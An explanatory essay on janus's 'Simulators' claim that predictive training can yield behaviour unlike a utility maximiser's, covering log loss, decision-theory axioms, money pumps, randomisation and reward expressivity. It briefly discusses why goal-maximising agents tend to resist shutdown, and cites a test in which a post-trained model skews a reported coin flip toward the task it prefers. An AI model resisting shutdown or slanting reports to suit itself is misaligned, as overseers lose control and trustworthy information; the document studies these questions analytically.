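# Whether predictive training objectives can yield behaviour that utility maximisers would not show

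## What is claimed about prediction and utility?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers build chatbots and software agents on such models, usually starting by training the network to predict a very large collection of mostly human writing. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, developed around a different picture, in which a powerful AI is an agent that picks whatever action best serves its goal. Decision theory defines such an agent precisely as a maximiser of expected utility.

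The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the September 2022 essay *Simulators* that the idea of a utility maximiser does not fit systems trained on prediction. Such training can reward a model for reproducing behaviour that is random, inconsistent or open to correction, and janus held that a utility maximiser would not behave in those ways.

### Predicting the next token

Next-token prediction means predicting each token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, then in the sentence "Anna ordered the soup", a language model predicts "ordered" from "Anna", "the" from "Anna ordered", and "soup" from "Anna ordered the".

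Suppose that after "Anna ordered the", the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "soup", 0.3 to "fish" and 0.2 to "salad". (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) These probabilities are the model's *report*. The training program computes a penalty called the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the word was "soup", 1.20 if it was "fish" and 1.61 if it was "salad". The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next token.

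Training cannot bring this penalty down to zero, because similar passages end differently. Suppose writers follow "Anna ordered the" with "soup" 50% of the time, "fish" 30% and "salad" 20%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 1.03. A model that assigns 0.98 to "soup" and 0.01 to each of the others averages 2.31, because its penalty is large whenever the next word is "fish" or "salad". Matching the frequencies always minimises average log loss, and the proof is short. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a coverage metric because a model scores well only if it covers as much as possible of what the data contain.

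Researchers often quote the loss as *perplexity*, the exponential of its average. In the soup example the perplexity is 2.8, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. Frontier AI labs still use the measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in November 2026 as the shared metric for such limits.

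To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities in the model's report, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and draws again. Before each draw, the program adjusts the probabilities using a setting called *temperature* (T). It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, soup rises from 0.5 to 0.66 and salad falls from 0.2 to 0.11. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of soup approaches 1.

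A network that has had only this training is a *base model*. *Post-training* is any later training, by further examples or by rewards, that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. The difference matters here because janus was writing about prediction alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates it with a test from the AI company Anthropic. In the test message, a user promises to flip a coin and then ask for one of two tasks, depending on the result. The assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes one task (a probability exercise) and dislikes the other (a script for poisoning a city's water). The message breaks off just before the result. When heads meant the probability exercise, the post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

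### Maximising expected utility

Now suppose that someone offers Ben a choice between £10 for certain and a coin flip that pays £30 on heads and nothing on tails. Ben's *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome according to how much he values it: 0 for nothing, 0.6 for £10 and 1 for £30. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome *o* is if he takes it:

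EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*)

The flip comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the certain £10 comes to 0.6, so Ben takes the £10. A *utility maximiser* is an agent that always chooses this way, using one fixed utility function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this rule is the correct way to make decisions under some reasonable assumptions, as the researcher Vanessa Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021).

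Ben takes the £10 every time if the coin's probability of landing heads is 0.59, and flips every time if it is 0.61. Being less sure of the coin can change which option he chooses, but it never makes him divide his choices between the two unless they are exactly tied. In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and Ben's policy puts all its probability on the best action.

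Two other terms janus uses are *incoherent* and *corrigible*. Choices are incoherent when no single utility function over the stated outcomes can reproduce them. For example, if Anna prefers soup to fish, fish to salad and salad to soup, no utilities assigned to the three dishes can match her preferences. A system is corrigible when it does not resist correction, a change of its goals or shutdown; in a stronger sense, it helps with them. Maximising tends to conflict with corrigibility because an agent that wants some outcome will usually get less of it if somebody switches the agent off.

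### The argument and its four reasons

The argument is that log loss is lowest when a model's predictions match the text, and text can record any sort of behaviour. So if the data contain actions that are, in janus's words, "corrigible, incoherent, stochastic, irrational, or otherwise anti-natural to expected utility maximization", training rewards the model for giving those actions their proper probability. The developer needs only the data and does not have to write down a goal that would lead an agent to act that way.

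This claim is about the target of training. janus assumed that training had worked as intended, which set aside the separate question of whether a network trained towards that target might pick up goals of its own. Four observations about text and log loss are meant to show that the target differs from a utility maximiser.

People seldom do what would best serve their own goals, because they have limited time to think and are habitual and fickle. If amateur chess players in a certain kind of position leave the queen undefended one time in ten, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives that blunder a probability of 0.1. A model that can identify the best move does not lower its expected loss by predicting only that move. However, a base model's mistakes may come either from copying human error or from failing to fit the data, and only copying supports janus's claim. Kalai, Nachum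 and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained base model will produce errors even when its training text has none, because some facts follow no pattern that a network could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays.

Different passages also serve conflicting goals, since different people wrote them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, modelled this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and then sampled new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an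 author who believed everything, so no coherent set of beliefs fits the whole output. But the network represented which type of author was supposed to be writing, since a simple classifier could identify the type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

The experiment is a toy, and it concerns beliefs rather than the goals janus discusses, but its structure applies to goals too. Andreas notes that single documents on the web are mostly coherent, at least locally, so a model that fits them well should contradict itself much more between documents than within one.

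Some tokens are not anyone's action. *Simulators* gives the example of the year in a timestamp, which no character chooses in pursuit of a goal and which takes knowledge of the world to predict. Real data contain many such tokens. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the metadata of a programming notebook, including the Python version number. This observation seems the weakest of the four, because a maximiser could also predict timestamps if it had some use for them. The example establishes only that a utility function would be an odd way to summarise the data.

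Finally, log loss favours spreading probability over several tokens when the next one is uncertain, and the greater the uncertainty, the wider the spread. Maximisers, janus remarked, are not supposed to grow more random as they grow less sure. Suppose instead that a model must name one word and gets a point if it is right. Always naming soup earns 0.5 points on average, while naming soup, fish and salad in proportion to their frequencies earns 0.38. Under log loss, a model that put all its probability on soup would score worse than one that matched the frequencies. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models score answers in roughly the first way, with nothing for "I don't know", so a confident guess is the best policy.

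*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives conditions under which a base model's probabilities for whole answers, not only single tokens, should match how often those answers are right. The derivation depends on log loss. The paper finds no reason to expect this match in models post-trained with rewards, though its theory does not rule it out.

### Any goal, at any level of skill

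janus generalised these considerations into the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can portray agents that pursue any objective, at any level of competence up to the model's own. The name comes from an older thesis in alignment theory, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. The version for predictors follows from the older thesis if agents are assumed to be predictable in principle.

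If the thesis is right, predictive training does not push a model to become a better agent as its loss falls. A model that gets better at predicting amateur chess, for example, gets better at predicting the amateurs' bad moves as well as their good ones.

In the essay, janus concedes that anything can be trivially modelled as a utility maximiser. A rock or a chess engine, for example, maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to everything else. So janus's stated conclusion is about description: a utility function explains the training data poorly, and the best predictor of those data is "not well-described" as a maximiser. The stronger conclusion, that prediction can produce behaviour no maximiser would show, requires specifying which utility functions count.

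### Report, sampled behaviour and character

"The model's behaviour" can mean at least three things, and many disagreements about language models come from confusing them. The *report* is the list of probabilities that the network outputs for the next token. The *sampled behaviour* is the text, or series of actions, produced by drawing tokens one after another. The *character*, which janus and others call a "simulacrum", is the writer, person or agent whose behaviour that text portrays, such as the assistant that answers a chatbot's users.

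Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, have an example that separates them well. A user plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object without naming it. The chatbot agrees, answers the questions, and at the end reveals that it was thinking of, say, a piano. Consider the sentence "It settled on an object before the first question." Of the character this is true, since that is how the story in the dialogue goes. Of the report it is false. Just before the reveal, the report spreads its probability over the objects that fit the answers so far, and if the user has the last reply generated again, the sampled text will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. (A chatbot that first writes its choice in a hidden note escapes this, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge, because the choice is then part of the text.)

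The word "random" needs the same care. Given the same text, the network computes the same report each time, and a forecaster who cared only about log loss would also give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the report alone cannot distinguish the predictor from a maximiser. Randomness enters when a program draws a word from the report, and how random the draw is depends on the temperature somebody chose. Anna may have known that she wanted the soup well before she ordered. The report spreads its probabilities because the words "Anna ordered the" reveal so little about her, so a model trained on a record of people who had all made up their minds can still behave randomly.

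## What behaviour does utility maximisation rule out?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions under which an agent's preferences match some utility function. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as Ben's coin flip for £30, and a certain £10 counts as a lottery with one outcome. Write L ≽ M if an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms that the theorem assumes:

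- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Independence*: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every lottery N and every probability p between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1−p)N.

Completeness rules out Anna having no view on how an apple compares with a banana, though she can be indifferent between them. Independence is less obvious. Suppose one coin gives Anna an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another coin with the same weighting gives her a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If she prefers apples to bananas, independence requires her to prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted, because they differ only in what she gets on heads.

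The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) · u(o),

where L(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L. Ben's case shows roughly how the proof goes. Give £30 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of winning £30 is exactly as good to Ben as £10 for certain, and if that chance is 0.6, then 0.6 is the utility of £10. Now offer him a lottery that pays £10 half the time and £30 the other half. By independence he can replace the £10 with a 0.6 chance of £30, which leaves him with a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 chance of £30. Every lottery over the three amounts reduces to a single chance of £30 in this way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and Ben prefers whichever lottery has more of it. The scale is arbitrary. As Levine (2026), in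 *Math for AI safety*, states the result, u is unique up to replacing it with au + b for some positive a, so utilities of 10, 16 and 20 would describe Ben equally well.

People break these axioms in a well-known pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain £1 million in the first and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second. In expected utility terms, the first choice implies that 0.11 · u(£1m) is greater than 0.10 · u(£5m) + 0.01 · u(£0), and the second implies that it is smaller. No utility function over amounts of money can produce both choices.

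The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and it does not show that any person or machine does. An agent that satisfies them chooses as if it calculated utilities, but it need not calculate them.

### A money pump

The usual argument for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that breaking them leaves the agent worse off. Suppose Anna, who prefers soup to fish, fish to salad and salad to soup, would pay 50p for each improvement. She starts with a salad. A waiter offers her fish in exchange for the salad and 50p, and she accepts. She then swaps the fish and 50p for soup, and the soup and another 50p for a salad. Now she has the dish she started with and £1.50 less. If she came with £10, she would have no money left after twenty swaps.

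Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Anna is worse off by her own standards, because she would rather have a salad and £10 than a salad and £8.50.

Anna is safe if nobody makes the offers, or if she notices the pattern and stops. The argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer cycles in agents that trade a lot, but we can conclude little from it about agents that do not. Levine argues that agents with cyclic preferences end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

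### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose Anna says she enjoyed the swapping. A salad after three trades is then a different outcome from a salad on arrival, and £1.50 was a fair price for the entertainment. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more ordinary example. A traveller pays an airline to go to Paris and then pays it again to come back. This is not a money pump, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris and then come home.

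Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this freedom into an objection to the whole style of argument. Let an outcome be a complete history: everything the agent has observed and done, in order. Take any policy that picks one definite action after each history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy receives 1 at every step, and no other policy can receive more, so it maximises U. The same construction works for any behaviour. Grace's version of the example is a creature that lies on the ground and twitches, which maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. A creature that acts at random maximises a utility function that gives every history the same value, since all its actions are then equally good. Janus's remark that a rock maximises something uses the same construction.

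Shah concluded that knowing an agent is a utility maximiser does not help us determine whether it pursues goals in the ordinary sense. This is awkward for the argument about prediction, because if every behaviour maximises some utility function, utility maximisation does not rule out any behaviour.

One reply is to fix the outcomes before looking at the behaviour. If the outcomes are dishes and sums of money, Anna's cycle is inconsistent even if she enjoys the swapping. The theorem then rules out some behaviour again, but which behaviour it rules out can depend on how the outcomes are chosen. The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximising trader whenever the trader's next move is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. If profit is the only outcome, this program is incoherent, because it takes £100 over nothing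 when the trade is legal and nothing over £100 when the trade is illegal. If outcomes include the program's actions, a simple utility function fits it perfectly. Neither choice of outcomes is wrong. A regulator would want to include the actions, while someone worried about a program that will do anything for profit would want to count only profit.

The other reply is to keep complete histories and ask whether the utility function is a *shorter* description than the behaviour itself. A full record of which dish Anna picks from each pair of 20 dishes has 190 entries, but if her preferences are complete and transitive, a ranking of the 20 dishes gives the same information. Adding lotteries makes the number of possible choices infinite, yet under the four axioms 20 numbers are enough to determine them all. Shah's U is no shorter than the behaviour, because it needs an entry for every action after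 every history. It is just the policy in a different notation. (Bowling and colleagues add that a reward signal calculated from utilities over whole histories might be impossible for any agent with limited memory to compute.) By contrast, "It prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing" describes a chess engine in one line and helps to predict its moves in positions that nobody has ever seen.

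This second reply makes being a utility maximiser a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The reply also fits janus's conclusion, which was only that a utility function describes a text predictor poorly.

Both replies also need an assumption about what the agent believes. The amateur who leaves the queen undefended may want to lose it, or may want to win and have missed the threat. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs, and we cannot tell them apart by observation alone. Changing the circumstances helps somewhat. Levine imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and cools the room further. Saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees therefore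 predicts its behaviour well only while it is wired to a heater.

### Pressure towards coherence

Shah's objection is about what is logically possible. Grace accepts it on those terms but argues that the likelihood of different behaviours is what matters. Grace also argues that an agent can be internally incoherent even when an observer could explain away everything it does.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but can't be used in the morning. A determined observer could explain these choices as a preference for agreeing to things. But if the program actually prefers better memberships and saving money, and weighs the two differently in each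 comparison, those preferences give it a reason to change. If it does not change itself, its developers have a reason to change it, and programs that waste less money may displace it.

Grace expects such repairs to be modest. A creature that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then work against itself less, and so pursue its original aims more effectively. This is why she thinks pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goals.

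She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years under it. She also says that the arguments may not apply to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. The gym program has a preference that the wasted dollar frustrates, but a text predictor that has learned to give a probability of 0.1 to an amateur's blunder may have no such preference, in which case the blunder is no reason for it to change.

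In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not mention losses. The "Dutch book" arguments do, but they concern people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley does not deny that money pumps exist, but these are arguments with their own assumptions, one of which he thinks is doubtful.

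Utility maximisation rules out incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to one side tests whether the agent is indifferent. An agent indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets the extra dollar, but an agent that cannot rank the egg against the album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It violates completeness, so no utility function over these outcomes represents the agent.

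A money pump can exploit an agent with preferential gaps. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It doesn't consider what it receives in either swap worse than what it gives up, yet it ends up a dollar poorer. However, its preferences never forced it to make either swap. Thornley suggests that the agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He proves that the rule defeats every money pump against incompleteness and never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

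The same rule would stop Anna from losing money, but only by making her act against a preference. Once she has given up the salad for fish, the rule forbids her to take soup, because she likes soup less than salad, even though she likes soup more than fish. With cyclic preferences, she must either lose money or go without something she wants, whereas someone with only a gap in their preferences can avoid both.

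Grace and Thornley therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The pressure Grace describes comes from waste, so it should act on cyclic preferences and on inconsistent exchange rates like those of the gym program. Thornley's agent wastes nothing, so the money pump gives no reason for training or competition to fill in its missing preferences. Something else might still fill them in, such as a developer who finds a decisive agent more useful. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but he assumes completeness when arguing for the other three, so those arguments do not apply to an agent like Thornley's.

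Thornley's result still depends on what we count as an outcome. His agent's rule refers to offers it has already refused. If we counted complete histories as outcomes, Shah's construction would give this agent a utility function, as it does for any other agent.

### When a maximiser randomises

Behaviour can also look unlike a maximiser's because it is random. Against fixed odds, an agent that maximises expected utility never has anything to gain from randomising. If its policy takes action a with probability π(a), its expected utility is

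Σ π(a) · EU(a),

which is an average of the expected utilities of the separate actions. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If Ben flips the coin with probability q and otherwise takes the £10, he gets 0.5q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.1q, which is highest when q is zero.

The average equals the largest number when every action the policy takes is tied for best, and a maximiser may then randomise among those actions in any proportions. But a small change can break a tie. If Anna is exactly indifferent between soup and fish and the restaurant takes a penny off the fish, she should order fish every time. A tie also allows any split, so it cannot explain why somebody orders soup 50% of the time rather than 90%.

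Preferential gaps can produce random choices that persist even when one option is improved by a penny. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person with several competing utility functions, so one option may be better by one function and worse by another. On a common account, such a person first discards the options they consider worse than some alternative, then picks among the rest by some secondary criterion, often with an element of chance. An observer who saw only a few of these choices could easily conclude that the person valued the options equally.

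The averaging argument also assumes that the odds do not depend on the policy, which is false if somebody can predict the policy. Suppose Ben hides a coin heads up or tails up, and an opponent who knows his habits guesses which. Ben loses £1 if the guess is right and wins £1 if it is wrong. If he chooses heads with probability p, the opponent guesses the more likely side, and Ben's average result is 1 − 2 · max(p, 1 − p) pounds. Always choosing heads loses £1 a round, and choosing heads 80% of the time loses 60p on average. A fair toss breaks even on average, which is the best he can do, so a maximiser in Ben's position will randomise on purpose.

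Levine describes how computer programs that can read each other's code can use chance. A program can decide whether to cooperate by running a copy of its opponent and observing what it does. If the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever decides. To avoid this, each program can have a small probability of acting without simulating. If that probability is 5% at each level, the chain of simulations stops after about twenty levels on average.

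The last exception can arise without an opponent, when the agent has imperfect memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the absent-minded driver, whose route has two identical-looking junctions. At either one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. His payoff is 0 if he exits at the first junction, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he continues past both.

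He would like to continue once and then exit. He cannot plan to do so, because whatever rule he adopts will apply at both junctions. A rule of always exiting pays 0 and a rule of always continuing pays 1, so the best fixed choice yields 1. Now let him continue with probability p each time he reaches a junction. He exits at the second junction with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so his expected payoff is

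4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 4 × 2/9 + 4/9 = 4/3, a third more than the best fixed rule. The averaging argument fails because the expected payoff contains p², so it is not an average of the two fixed rules' payoffs. The driver also has to randomise separately at each junction. If he tossed one coin before setting out and followed the result at every junction, he would either exit at the first junction or never exit, and he could not average more than 1.

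The example became famous, however, for an apparent conflict between the driver's plan and his reasoning at a junction. Suppose he cannot randomise and sets out intending to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting therefore seems to be worth half of 4, which is 2, so he wants to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing new. Piccione and Rubinstein considered this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and at the junction do differ, but that careful analysis finds no inconsistency between them. Their dispute is about how to reason at the junction and does not affect the calculation of the best plan.

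### A usable meaning of "would not show"

A utility maximiser *would not show* a pattern of behaviour if no single utility function over outcomes makes every choice in the pattern a best choice, given the agent's beliefs about the odds. The outcomes must be listed beforehand and the beliefs stated. The list should contain things that someone has a reason to care about, such as meals, money or whether a task gets done, and leave out the complete history. Anna's cycle meets this definition, as do the usual answers to Allais's two questions. The choices of an agent with preferential gaps also meet it, once there are enough of them to show that a dollar makes no difference.

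Random behaviour needs more checking. Suppose a diner orders soup on 50% of evenings, fish on 30% and salad on 20%, and the evenings are alike in every way that matters to the diner. A utility maximiser could order this way if the three dishes were exactly tied. But if the restaurant then makes the fish slightly cheaper and the percentages hardly change, no utility function over dishes and money fits the diner's choices, unless the diner is hiding the order from a predictor or, like the driver, is applying one rule at several points that look the same.

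Accepting shutdown is different again, because taken by itself it is consistent. An agent would comply every time if its utility function gave the highest value to being off whenever its operators wanted it off. The claim that a maximiser would not accept shutdown is about particular utility functions, typically ones over the results of a task, which leave out what the operators want.

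## Can a prediction target specify what a reward function cannot?

A developer can specify how a model should behave either by collecting examples of the behaviour or by scoring what the model does. janus claimed that examples can specify some targets that no utility function can. The usual way to train a model with scores is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model takes actions, a program returns a number called a *reward* after each one, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. We can therefore test the claim by comparing the policies that are optimal under a reward with those that are optimal under log loss.

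### Expected reward and fixed actions

Suppose a program orders dinner and receives a reward R for each dish. Its expected reward for one order is

π(soup) · R(soup) + π(fish) · R(fish) + π(salad) · R(salad).

This is an average of the three rewards, so mixing can at best tie with always choosing the same dish, as with Ben's gamble. A developer who wants soup 50% of the time, fish 30% and salad 20% must therefore give all three dishes the same reward. But then every policy gets the same expected reward, including one that always orders salad.

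The possible policies form a triangle with the three fixed choices at its corners. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest at one corner, along one whole edge or everywhere on the triangle. The 50/30/20 policy lies inside the triangle, so it cannot be the only policy with the highest expected reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the equivalent for tasks with many steps. The agent moves between *states*, such as positions in a game, and the reward is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest step. They show in Proposition 1 that, for any such reward, each state has a list of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when every action it takes is on the list for the current state.

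The value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. These values are the same whichever optimal policy the agent follows, so the list for a state consists of the actions with the highest value there. Conversely, for any lists a developer writes, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the matching policies optimal.

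Now suppose a developer wants a program to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that policy is optimal, all three actions are on the list, so always playing rock is optimal as well. No Markovian reward makes equal play the only optimum. The proposition assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and that nobody is predicting its policy, so it does not cover the absent-minded driver or Ben's game with the hidden coin. (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a further reason to randomise, which is that an agent that always takes the same action may never discover a better one. That applies while the agent is learning and does not change which policy is best.)

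By the same proposition, a reward can specify any policy that takes one definite action in each state, since each list can contain a single action. This is Shah's construction again. A reward can even specify Anna's cycle if the state includes the dishes on offer. The developer rewards choosing soup over fish, fish over salad, and salad over soup. The result is a utility function over combinations of dish and menu, but Anna's choices are still incoherent over dishes alone.

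For fixed behaviour, then, prediction only saves a developer the trouble of deciding on the right action for every state.

### Tasks that depend on earlier steps

Markovian rewards also fail on some tasks that involve no randomness. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only policies that take one definite action in each state. It proves that for some sets of these policies, no Markovian reward makes every policy in the set better than every policy outside it. It also proves that some rankings of policies, and some rankings of whole sequences of actions, cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward.

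One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable: always north, always south, always east and always west. If all four are optimal, then every direction is a best action at every square, so a robot that turns at every square is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

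Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which condition these tasks break. A Markovian reward can represent preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. In terms of utilities,

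u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. An earlier step can weaken a later preference or cancel it, but cannot reverse it. The robot's task needs a reversal. If the robot reaches a square while moving north, it should prefer to leave northwards, and if it reaches the same square while moving east, it should prefer to leave eastwards.

Without the fifth axiom, a reward function can still represent the preferences if it can depend on the whole history. The robot's reward, for example, could subtract a point for every turn. A history-dependent reward is the fairer comparison with a language model, because the model's next-token predictions also depend on the preceding text.

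A reward of this kind still cannot require randomness from an agent that sees its own history, because the utility of a mixture of histories is the average of their utilities. Suppose a text records the routes of many robots, with a quarter of them going in each of four directions. A model that predicts the text well gives each direction a probability of 0.25 at the first step, then gives a probability close to 1 to the direction already taken. The penalty for turning makes a robot keep to its first direction, but it leaves the four directions tied at the first step, so a robot that always goes north scores as well as one that picks a direction at random. Any reward that breaks the tie makes picking evenly at random worse than always taking the direction with the highest reward.

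### Why only the true probabilities minimise log loss

Suppose that after some passage the next token is x with probability p(x), and that a model reports q(x). Its average log loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) · ln q(x).

The difference between this and the loss of a model that reports the true probabilities is

L(q) − L(p) = −Σ p(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x)).

For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z = 1. Putting z = q(x)/p(x) gives

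L(q) − L(p) ≥ −Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x) − 1) = Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) ≥ 0.

The sums cover the tokens that can come next, so the p(x) add up to 1 and the q(x) add up to at most 1. The difference is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every token, so any other report has a higher average loss.

Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to weather forecasting around 1950, when Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's solution, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, is strictly proper too. According to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), log loss is essentially the only strictly proper score that depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

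Waghmare and Ziegel also give a version of the result that applies to a language model, which makes a separate report after each passage. The average loss over all passages is lowest only if the report is correct after essentially every passage that occurs. Reports after passages that never occur do not affect it. The proof therefore does not determine what the model will report if a user types something unlike any training text.

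Suppose "Anna ordered the" is followed by "soup" 70% of the time and "fish" 30%. The table gives the average log loss for several reports in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. It also gives the chance that a word drawn from each report matches the word in the data.

| Probability reported for "soup" | Average log loss (nats) | Chance that a drawn word matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% |
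| 0.7 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 69.6% |
| 1 | infinite | 70% |

With the honest report, the drawn word matches 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, whereas always saying "soup" would match 70% of the time. If a program earns a point for every match, its expected reward is therefore highest when it always says "soup", so a developer who used the same data to reward matches would train the randomness out of the program. Reproducing random behaviour depends on how the developer scores the model against the record of that behaviour, as well as on the record itself.

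### The predictor as a maximiser

Against fixed odds, a maximiser never gains by mixing its actions. The average log score seems to contradict this, because it is an expected value like any other, yet it is highest for a report that mixes "soup" and "fish".

The paradox disappears once we specify what the actions are. If the action is a word, the averaging argument applies to the word probabilities. But if the action is a report of those probabilities, each possible report is a separate option with its own expected score. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) uses the second framing, in which a person reports a distribution q before x appears and then receives a payoff of ln q(x). The expected payoff is highest if and only if q is the true distribution.

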